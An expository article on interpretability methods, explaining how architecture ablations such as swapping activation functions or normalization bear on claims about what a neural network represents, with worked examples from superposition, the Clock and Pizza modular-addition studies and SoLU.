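# Inferring what a neural network represents from how architecture changes affect its performance

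## Networks, representations and three ways to remove a part

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. People choose its architecture: how many layers it has, how they connect, and which mathematical functions sit between them. A training procedure then adjusts the weights over many examples so that the network gives better outputs. Nobody writes down what the numbers inside the finished network stand for, so interpretability researchers try to find out. In one method, they change the architecture, train the new version, compare its performance with the original's, and infer from the difference what the original network was representing.

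### Layers, neurons and activation functions

A layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector). Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of that list, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. For neuron i with inputs x₁ to xₘ, the output is

yᵢ = f(wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₘxₘ + bᵢ)

These outputs are the layer's activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. Common choices for f are:

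- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below x
- tanh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x)) / (exp(x) + exp(−x))

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU is a smoothed ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* that ReLU gates an input by its sign, while GELU weights it by how large it is compared with other inputs. GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, and from about 3 upward it nearly matches ReLU. Tanh squeezes everything into the range from −1 to 1, so inputs of 3 and 30 come out nearly equal. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the language models BERT, GPT-3 and BLOOM use GELU. PaLM and Llama use SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together after passing one of them through a nonlinear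 function.

### The transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module and a feed-forward module (also called an MLP), and each module adds its output to the stream. A token's final vector is therefore its starting vector plus the outputs of all the modules. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this the usual way to view the architecture.

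Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head, one of several working side by side in the module, scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

softmax(v)ᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₙ))

Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head then adds up vectors computed from the tokens, each multiplied by its token's weight. The weights are positive and always sum to 1, even when no token is relevant.

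The feed-forward module handles one token at a time:

MLP(x) = W₂ · f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ usually expands the vector to four times its width and W₂ shrinks it back. In the smallest GPT-2, the 2019 model family from OpenAI that most experiments of this kind still use, that means going from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back, at a cost of 4.7 million weights per layer. As Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, spells out, the activation function is what makes this expansion worth anything. Take f away and the formula becomes W₂W₁x + W₂b₁ + b₂, which is one linear map plus a constant, however many neurons sit in the middle. (The whole transformer does not become linear when this happens. Softmax is still nonlinear, and so is normalization, described below.)

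Researchers mostly measure performance with the cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Perplexity is exp(loss). A model that always gave the right token a 1-in-20 chance would have a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 3.10 for the smallest GPT-2 on web text, a perplexity of about 22. A difference of 0.05 in loss is a difference of about 5% in perplexity. Absolute values depend heavily on the test text and on how much context the model gets, so comparisons mean little unless the text and conditions are the same. Balogh, for example, reports baseline perplexities of 34.8, 27.2 and 23.0 for the same GPT-2 Medium in different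 experiments.

### Normalization

Before a module reads the residual stream, a transformer normally rescales the vector to a standard size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. For a vector x of n numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

where training sets the gains gᵢ and the biases bᵢ. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling mattered and the subtraction of the mean did not. Their RMSNorm keeps only the rescaling:

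RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

For the vector (1, 7), with gains of 1 and biases of 0, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm gives (−1, 1). The root mean square is √(50/2) = 5, so RMSNorm gives (0.2, 1.4). Multiplying the vector by ten also multiplies the mean, standard deviation and root mean square by ten, so both outputs stay the same. Any positive factor cancels like this, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. A module that reads the normalized copy therefore loses any information carried by the vector's length, although the length survives in the stream itself. LayerNorm discards a bit more, because adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change its output either, so for a vector of two numbers it preserves only which one was larger.

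Baroni and colleagues point out that in a trained network one can merge the mean subtraction, the gains and the biases into the neighboring weights. The division has to stay, because the divisor changes with every input. Normalization was introduced to help training, but it is also a nonlinear step that a network could use.

### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network's activations encode, such as the text being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in activation space, so that each feature present in the input adds a multiple of its own vector to the activations. A representation claim is a statement about what information a network's activations carry, in what form, and what the network uses it for. Activations may well carry information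 that no later part of the network uses.

Whether there is reason to expect each feature to have its own neuron depends on the coordinates. If all the word vectors at a network's input are rotated and the weights that read them are given the reverse rotation, the network computes exactly what it did before, but each coordinate now holds a different mixture of the old ones. Nothing in the design favors one set of axes there, and the same is true of the residual stream. An activation function does favor particular axes, because it acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would change the result. Axes that the architecture or the training singles out form a privileged basis, and features may line up with them, though nothing guarantees it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, whereas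 Elhage and colleagues mostly keep the word for coordinates in a privileged basis, where it makes sense to ask what a single coordinate represents.

Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. One explanation is that the features point in directions between the neuron axes. If French text adds (1, 1) to the activations of a pair of neurons and baseball adds (1, −1), both neurons respond to both topics. Two neurons have enough dimensions for two features, so half the sum of the activations recovers the French feature exactly, and half the difference recovers the baseball feature.

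Superposition is a different explanation: the network encodes more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. Let French text set two neurons n₁ and n₂ to (1, 0), baseball to (0, 1) and computer code to (1, 1). The first neuron now responds to French and to code, the second to baseball and to code. The next layer can still tell the three apart:

- French: ReLU(n₁ − n₂)
- baseball: ReLU(n₂ − n₁)
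- code: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

When only one feature is present, its detector alone gives a 1. But a French article about baseball produces (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), so only the code detector responds. Such errors are called interference, and the scheme is useful only if the features rarely occur together. It also relies on the ReLU, because any plain weighted sum of the two neurons that gives 1 for French and 0 for baseball must also give 1 for code.

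Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. A network trained on frequently active features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room to store extra features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

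### What "ablation" can mean

The word "ablation" comes from surgery and the study of the brain. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes lesion studies, in which damage to a brain region leads to a deficit in behavior and researchers infer that the region helped to produce that behavior. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, trace the technical use to Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who proposed removing components of a complex system to learn what each contributed. They also observe that deep learning researchers have since applied the term to a wide range of experiments, most of which make the change before training and serve to justify a design choice afterwards. Shazeer (2020), for instance, swapped activation functions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* to find out which gave better quality. Anyone who uses such work as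 evidence about representations is usually relying on results collected for another purpose.

Removing a part of a network can mean at least three different operations, and the nonlinearity f in a feed-forward layer can illustrate all of them.

In an architecture ablation, the researcher changes f in the design, trains a new network from scratch and compares it with one that has the usual f. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) reports a typical case, in which copies of a small BERT model differed only in their activation function and trained for 3,000 steps on the same text. ReLU and GELU finished 0.002 apart in loss, far less than the variation between random seeds. With losses near 6.7, a perplexity of about 800, these networks were still early in training, so the comparison mostly shows how fast they learn. The altered network in such an ablation never had the original part. All its weights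 developed with the change in place, and it may have settled on quite different internal solutions. The researcher is therefore using measurements of the new network to support a claim about what the original one represents.

Component ablation involves no further training. The researcher takes a finished network, disables or replaces a part, and runs it. Setting activations to zero can cause disruptions that never arise in normal operation, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions. Common alternatives are the part's average activation or its activation on some other input. For a nonlinearity, Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, used a gentler substitute. Whipp recorded the inputs and outputs of a trained feed-forward block over thousands of tokens, solved for the linear map that best reproduces the outputs, and replaced only that block with the map. Ablation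 measures the original network minus one part, with no chance for the rest to adapt. The later layers remain tuned to the old block's exact outputs, so the damage reflects both what the removed part contributed and how much unfamiliar input disrupts the rest of the network. In the first block of one small Llama-style model, a linear map that captured 96% of the variance in the outputs still raised perplexity by 76 points.

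Removal by fine-tuning takes the part out while training continues. *Layer Folding* (2021) does this gradually, replacing the nonlinearity f(x) with the blend (1 − α) · f(x) + α · x. α starts at 0, and a penalty during fine-tuning pushes it toward 1, where the nonlinearity is gone. Balogh replaced feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Medium one at a time with frozen linear maps, fine-tuning the other layers for 50 steps after each replacement. Whipp also ran a fine-tuned version, but trained only the replacement and froze the rest of the network. Interpreting these experiments therefore requires knowing which weights were trained and for how long.

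The network now being measured started from the original's weights and has had some further training, usually short compared with full training, in which to work around the gap. A good final score may mean that f did little, or that other weights learned to do what it did. Extra training also improves the score on its own. After fine-tuning, Balogh's model with four linear layers reached a perplexity 13.5% below the original's, but the same amount of fine-tuning with every nonlinearity in place lowered it by 14.8%, so the first result does not show that the nonlinearities were doing harm. Only a version that kept the nonlinear path, and learned how much to use it, beat that control. Balogh did not train a network from scratch with linear middle layers, but expects that one would do better still, since it would never come to rely on a nonlinearity it lacks.

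Training a network without a part and damaging that part after training can lead to opposite conclusions about its importance. DETR is a transformer that finds objects in images, with an encoder that processes the image and a decoder that produces the boxes. When its designers trained it without the encoder layers, it lost 3.9 points of average precision, less than it lost from some other changes. From those results, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder's attention would be the least sensitive of the parts they planned to damage in the finished network. It was the most sensitive, and setting half of its attention weights to zero lowered the score for box placement by 39 points. The sizes of the two drops can't be compared because the interventions and metrics differ somewhat, but the ranking still reversed. The most likely reason is that a network can learn to do the encoder's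 work elsewhere only if the encoder is missing during training.

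## The argument from performance to representation, premise by premise

The DETR reversal matters mainly when researchers use architecture ablations to infer what a network represents, rather than only to choose between designs. A lower score supports such an inference only with further assumptions, which are easy to leave unstated.

### What "represents" can mean

The claim that a language model represents whether a text is in French may be about information (an observer could tell French from other text by the activations), about form (French has its own direction or neuron) or about use (later layers use the difference and the output depends on it).

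Evidence for one of these may not establish the others. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, yet the pond doesn't represent the word. According to the mainstream philosophical theories they draw on, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behavior in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. The two-neuron scheme for French, baseball and code can misrepresent, since a French article about baseball activates the code detector.

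Performance bears most directly on which information a network uses, because information that no later layer reads can't change the score. But people often want to draw conclusions about the form of the representation, such as that a layer stores its features in superposition.

### Why the mapping needs limits

A claim about form needs a rule for matching activations with meanings, and a rule that is too permissive makes the claim empty. Suppose a neuron's activation is the input number n. A powerful enough decoder can determine from this activation, without error, whether n is prime, but the decoder computes that answer, not the network. A decoder limited to a weighted sum and a threshold could only determine whether n is above or below some value.

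Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general version of this. Their subject is causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network's activations, runs the network on one input, and swaps in that part of the activations from a run on another input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, over many such swaps, the algorithm counts as a description of the network. The pairing goes through a reversible mapping of the activations, which researchers usually restrict to a rotation or something close to it. Sutter and colleagues dropped the restriction and showed that a mapping then exists that fits any algorithm to any network, given five assumptions:

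- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

This works for much the same reason as the prime-number decoder. Every input produces distinct activations, so the mapping can itself identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and, after a swap, produce activations that make the later layers give the right output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

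Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The task was to complete a sentence that mentions, say, Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, it matched Pythia language models of every size they tried, even when the weights were random. But the match was poor when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the mapping. Requiring the mapping to generalize to new inputs therefore rules out at least some of the matches to networks that can't do the task. With a linear mapping, the match rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them toward linear representations, though they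 can't justify that formally.

The claim that "the network represents R" is incomplete until someone says which mappings count. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, say it should also specify the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. These details matter for architecture ablations. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic almost surely keep different inputs distinct at every layer, and other work suggests that trained ones come close. If so, changing the design will seldom remove information outright, but it can put the information into a form that later layers can't use, or increase the computation needed to obtain it.

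### The argument and its mirror image

With R standing for a representation specified in this way, the inference from a lower score runs as follows.

1. Blocking: the change of design prevents the network from representing R.
2. Exclusion: the change affects performance only by removing R.
3. Drop: the changed network, trained from scratch, performs worse than the original.
4. Conclusion: the original network used R.

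The argument is valid. If only the loss of R could have lowered the score, and the score is lower, then the original score depended on R. Someone argues this way if they train a network with SoLU, an activation function meant to discourage superposition, and take a drop in performance as proof that the ordinary network relied on superposition.

An unchanged score invites the reverse inference.

1. Blocking: the change prevents the network from representing R.
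2. No substitute: if the original network had used R, blocking it would have lowered performance.
3. No drop: the changed network performs as well as the original.
4. Conclusion: the original network did not use R.

The exclusion premise does not help here. A drop in performance is misleading when something unrelated to R goes wrong in the new network. An unchanged score is misleading when the new network does what R did in another way, or when an unrelated benefit of the change offsets the harm.

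### Other paths from architecture to performance

A change of design can reach the score by at least three routes:

- It changes what the trained network represents, and the new representation serves the task better or worse.
- It changes capacity, the range of functions that the design can compute at a given size.
- It changes trainability, how readily the training procedure finds a good solution among those functions.

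Removing the activation function from a feed-forward layer shows how hard it is to affect performance through one route alone. The change blocks superposition that relies on a ReLU, but it also stops the layer from computing any other nonlinear function, so the score would fall whether or not the network had used superposition. Normalization helps training, so changing it raises the same worry about trainability.

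Statisticians call a variable a mediator if a cause has some of its effect through it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the example of a program whose effect comes partly through re-employment. That part is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. In an architecture ablation, R is the mediator, and the direct effect includes whatever capacity and trainability do without going through R. Mueller and colleagues also organize their survey of interpretability around mediators, such as neurons and directions. Researchers in that field usually intervene on the mediator itself, whereas an ablation changes the architecture, which affects the mediator and much else.

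The exclusion premise is that the direct effect is zero. *Traditional Approach*, a chapter of an online statistics text, connects that assumption to instrumental variables, a technique economists use when they can't run the experiment they want. To learn how schooling affects wages, an economist might compare people who grew up near a college with people who grew up far from one. Distance affects how much schooling people get. If it affects wages only through schooling, which is the exclusion condition, any difference in wages between the two groups must come through schooling. The condition fails if living near a college also means living near better-paid jobs. Data on distance and wages alone can't show whether the condition holds, so the economist has to argue from knowledge of how distance could affect wages.

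In an architecture ablation, the researcher assigns the design, so no hidden trait of the network can have caused both the design and the score. The economist lacks this advantage but has a record of each person's schooling, whereas many ablation studies report the design and the score without measuring R in either network. Their conclusions about R then depend entirely on blocking and exclusion being true. Exclusion is an odd assumption to make about a part that engineers added specifically to improve capacity or trainability.

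### A needed part need not have the function that was lost

Nobody knows in advance what a neural network represents, so a mistaken inference about it can go unnoticed. To avoid this problem, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the processor from the late-1970s Atari game console as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

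Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. At most 385 others stopped one or two games when removed, and some of these stopped only one. One of them might be the "Donkey Kong transistor" by the logic of lesion studies. Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding bits, and a game fails if its program happens to need the operation. The effect of removing a transistor on *Donkey Kong* is therefore a poor guide to the effect on an untested game.

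Exclusion is the premise that fails, because the damage affected the game by disrupting addition, and no representation of *Donkey Kong* was involved. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) recounts an older version of the joke, in which a biologist removes the same transistor from a hundred radios, hears a statistically significant buzz, and concludes that the transistor is necessary for normal sound. That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't explain how the radio works.

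The chip can't retrain itself, so strictly speaking this lesson applies to ablating components without retraining. A performance drop that remains after retraining is more likely to mean that the missing part was hard to replace. But with retraining, the architecture change can also affect the whole course of training, which gives it many more ways to change the score.

Interventions can still be informative. Jonas and Kording say the lesions would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Millière and Buckner, who cite the chip study when they discuss the limits of ablation, answer that artificial networks allow far more precise interventions than a lesion. One of their examples is an experiment on BERT by Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), which used sentences where a relative clause separates a subject from its verb. The experimenters located the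 directions that distinguish words inside the clause from words outside it, then pushed the verb's representation to one side or the other. If BERT uses the distinction, one push should produce more agreement errors and the other fewer. General damage would not be expected to reduce errors, so the two-sided prediction is a better test than a drop in performance.

### Clock and Pizza: a different algorithm at the same accuracy

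The most discussed case involving unchanged performance comes from modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. In many of them, the learned vectors for the numbers lay on circles. On each circle, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is some multiple of 2π/59. Zhong and colleagues described two ways to add numbers stored like this.

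The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. That requires multiplication, since

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and attention can supply the multiplication, because it multiplies vectors by weights and computes both from the tokens. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line whose angle is half the sum, and the network then has to double that angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The two methods give each candidate answer c these scores, known as logits:

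- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both peak at the right answer, but in the Pizza algorithm the height of the peak depends on how far apart a and b are. On a twelve-hour clock face, 7 + 6 gives the answer 1 with a score of 0.97, while 10 + 3 gives the same answer with a score of 0.26. For 10 + 4, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint falls on the center and every answer scores zero. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer on another.

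Zhong and colleagues then varied the architecture gradually by mixing the learned attention weights with constant ones in a proportion α. At α = 1 the network had ordinary attention, and at α = 0 its attention could no longer depend on the tokens or multiply anything. At a width of 128, networks with high α showed features of the Clock and those with low α showed features of the Pizza, with a clear transition between them. In one network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Every run in the comparison reached 100% validation accuracy.

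Suppose a researcher had only those accuracies. Constant attention blocks the Clock and accuracy doesn't change, so the researcher would conclude, by the mirror argument, that the network with ordinary attention wasn't using the Clock. By Zhong and colleagues' account, that conclusion is wrong, because the network had a substitute for the Clock.

It is also hard to establish that an architecture change blocks a representation. Constant attention prevents the network from computing the angle of a + b inside the attention module, but the same angle still appears after the ReLUs in a slightly different form, multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b.

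The choice of measure matters too. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the six main dimensions of the number vectors, the Clock network still got everything right, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Accuracy on the intact networks couldn't show this difference because it was already at its ceiling.

The value of α at which the algorithm switched also rose as the networks got wider, which makes the three routes harder to separate. Width is the usual way to adjust capacity, so capacity apparently affects which representation the network learns. Someone who widens an altered network to match the original's capacity might therefore change its algorithm. These results cover only the networks with circles. About a third of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had them, and Zhong and colleagues left the others for future study.

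Two replies dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard them as implementations of one scheme, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone recover a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of near-equivalent candidates, and the network selects the candidate best supported across all the frequencies. They compare this to a search procedure that stays the same whether a programmer implements it with a list or a queue. On this view, whether the change of attention altered "the algorithm" depends on the level of description, so anyone making a claim about what a network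 represents has to specify the level.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the representations themselves are the same. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and analyzed all the neurons with a given frequency together. They also examined a Clock and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both of these models, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in what a group of neurons received, and the points formed the same disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. Only a design that had no attention and received the two number vectors side by side, rather than added, learned a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

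The shared disc seems well established, but the claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that networks with constant and with ordinary attention do the same thing goes somewhat beyond it. In their tables, the distance between the two designs was 0.78 on one of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had devised, where the most dissimilar pair of designs scored 1.35. On the other measure it was only 0.21, against 1.25. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons under ordinary attention respond directly to the sum a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

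The tests used to tell the algorithms apart can also mislead. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the standard building blocks of the Clock explain 81% of the variance in an artificial, perfect Pizza, and vice versa, so a good fit to one formula is weak evidence unless the other has been tested too. The paper's own networks, trained with several learning rules, scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure for which Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.85 for a Clock and 0.17 for a Pizza. Even scores this high may not identify the Clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that their torus networks also score high on this measure.

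The mirror argument's conclusion about the Clock is false if Zhong and colleagues are right, and true only by luck if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right. The accuracies are 100% in both cases, and all the evidence that bears on the dispute came from examining the networks' internals.

### The same picture from different internals

Accuracy is a coarse measure, and a finer one might do better. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines two networks with the same architecture that give practically the same output for every possible input.

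Each network that Kumar and colleagues studied draws one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and returns the pixel's color, so the picture is a complete record of what the network does. One network, which draws a skull, was bred on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favorites from a page of 15 pictures and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a copy of that architecture new random weights and successfully trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same skull.

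Each neuron also has one value per pixel, so its activity forms a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found no symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output. They also altered single weights. Some weights in the evolved network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while those in the trained network distorted the picture haphazardly. They call the trained network's condition a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, which interfere with unrelated things.

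Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they checked the trained network's principal components and when they moved all its weights at once in random directions. This addresses the objection that the network might look orderly in rotated coordinates. Given the result of Sutter and colleagues, some sufficiently elaborate mapping would presumably reveal the symmetry in the trained network too, so the claim of fracture is about the network's form under simple mappings.

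It is less clear how far the finding extends. The detailed evidence comes from three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to display, though they published all of them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts their hypothesis with the fact that some networks learn simple structures that apply across a whole task. The circles in modular addition look like an example. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up, gives a reason to expect fracture elsewhere, namely that orderly representations are rare among those that solve a given problem. Another follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), describes an extra training objective that encourages regular representations, which is a way to change the representation without changing the architecture.

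The skull example is enough to assess the argument from performance, because it shows that architecture and output together don't determine the representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) distinguishes networks that are equivalent under observation from networks that also agree under intervention. An architecture ablation compares designs by observing their output, but its conclusion, that the original network used R, is about one set of weights. Another set of weights with the same design and score might not use R, so researchers have to look for R in the network the claim is about, and in several trained copies if the claim is about the design.

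The skull also shows that two architectures can differ in trainability without differing in capacity. Kumar and colleagues could not reproduce the picture by gradient descent using the evolved network's original, irregular architecture, and succeeded only after rewriting it in layers. Yet the original architecture could draw the skull, because evolution had found weights that did so. A researcher who saw only the two final scores might well have concluded that the irregular architecture could not represent something the layered one could.

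### How far a drop should change a belief

A drop in performance is still some evidence for the claim about R in each of these cases. Its strength depends on how likely a drop would have been if the claim were false. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the size of this effect.

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that the original network is as likely as not to use R. If it does, the chance that the changed network performs worse is 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance is still 0.6, because the change also reduces capacity and makes training harder. After a drop, the probability that the network uses R is

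0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.6) = 0.6

The experiment has moved the researcher from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that controls, such as matching the two networks' capacity and checking that the new design trains properly, cut the chance of a misleading drop from 0.6 to 0.15. The same drop then gives

0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.15) ≈ 0.86

The drop can be exactly as large as before. What has changed is the number of other things that could have caused it.

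Repeating the uncontrolled experiment with new random seeds wouldn't have the same effect. Repetition guards against a chance drop, but lost capacity will lower the score in every run. Testing different changes that all block R would help more if their side effects were unrelated. Each would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so it would take five to outweigh the single controlled experiment, which multiplies them by 6.

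With the uncontrolled numbers, an unchanged score would lower the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.2. That result depends on the 0.9, which assumes that a network deprived of R would rarely find a substitute. If substitutes are as easy to find as in modular addition, the chance of a drop when the claim is true might be only 0.65, and an unchanged score would then lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.47.

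## Swapping the activation function

Swapping the activation function is among the simplest architecture ablations, and it affects every neuron in a network. In the best-known example, *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to make language models easier to interpret by replacing GELU with SoLU, a function meant to discourage superposition. Performance fell, then recovered when they added a LayerNorm. They took the two results together as evidence that ordinary networks use superposition.

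### SoLU and what it cost

GELU(x) is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) lies between 0 and 1. How much of a neuron's input gets through depends on that neuron alone. SoLU puts a softmax over the whole layer in place of the sigmoid, so the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the effect with layers of four neurons, in rounded numbers:

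- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes (2, 0, 2, 0)
- (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at (4, 0, 0, 0)
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

Large values suppress small ones, so a feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. The third vector also started out shorter, but spreading a feature shrinks it more even at equal length. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, yet SoLU shortens the first by 5% and the second by 75%.

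A network that relies on superposition should therefore perform worse with SoLU. SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models.

That figure comes from converting loss into an effective model size. Loss falls predictably as models of one design grow, so researchers can fit a curve to ordinary models of several sizes and find the size at which one would match the altered model. For example, if ordinary models with 1 and 2 billion parameters reach losses of 2.3 and 2.1, an altered model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 counts as 2×. On this scale, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 0.5 to 0.7 times their size. In the main experiments, a 5% change in effective size corresponded to about 0.01 in loss. At that rate, SoLU's penalty is roughly 0.07–0.14 in loss, or 7–15% in perplexity.

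The scale makes small differences visible, but its name can mislead. It converts any shortfall in performance into a lack of size, even if the network has enough capacity but trained badly.

### How the LayerNorm undoes the competition

Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU removed the performance penalty. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same settings, at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each SoLU model's effective size was within 5% of its ordinary counterpart's. On separate benchmarks, the SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no overall trend.

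A short derivation shows what the LayerNorm changed. Let S = exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ), the denominator of the softmax. It is the same number for every neuron, so

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / S

LayerNorm cancels the shared factor 1/S, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

All the competition between neurons came from S, and S no longer affects what the later layers receive. A network with the activation function x · exp(x), which acts on each neuron separately, would compute and learn exactly the same thing. The suppression remains only in the activations between SoLU and the LayerNorm, which are the activations Elhage and colleagues interpret.

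Take a feature spread over two neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks it to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and LayerNorm turns that into (1, 1, −1, −1). The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and then (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6). After SoLU one vector is seven times as long as the other, but after LayerNorm they are equally long. (A perfectly even pattern such as (1, 1, 1, 1) doesn't come back, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.)

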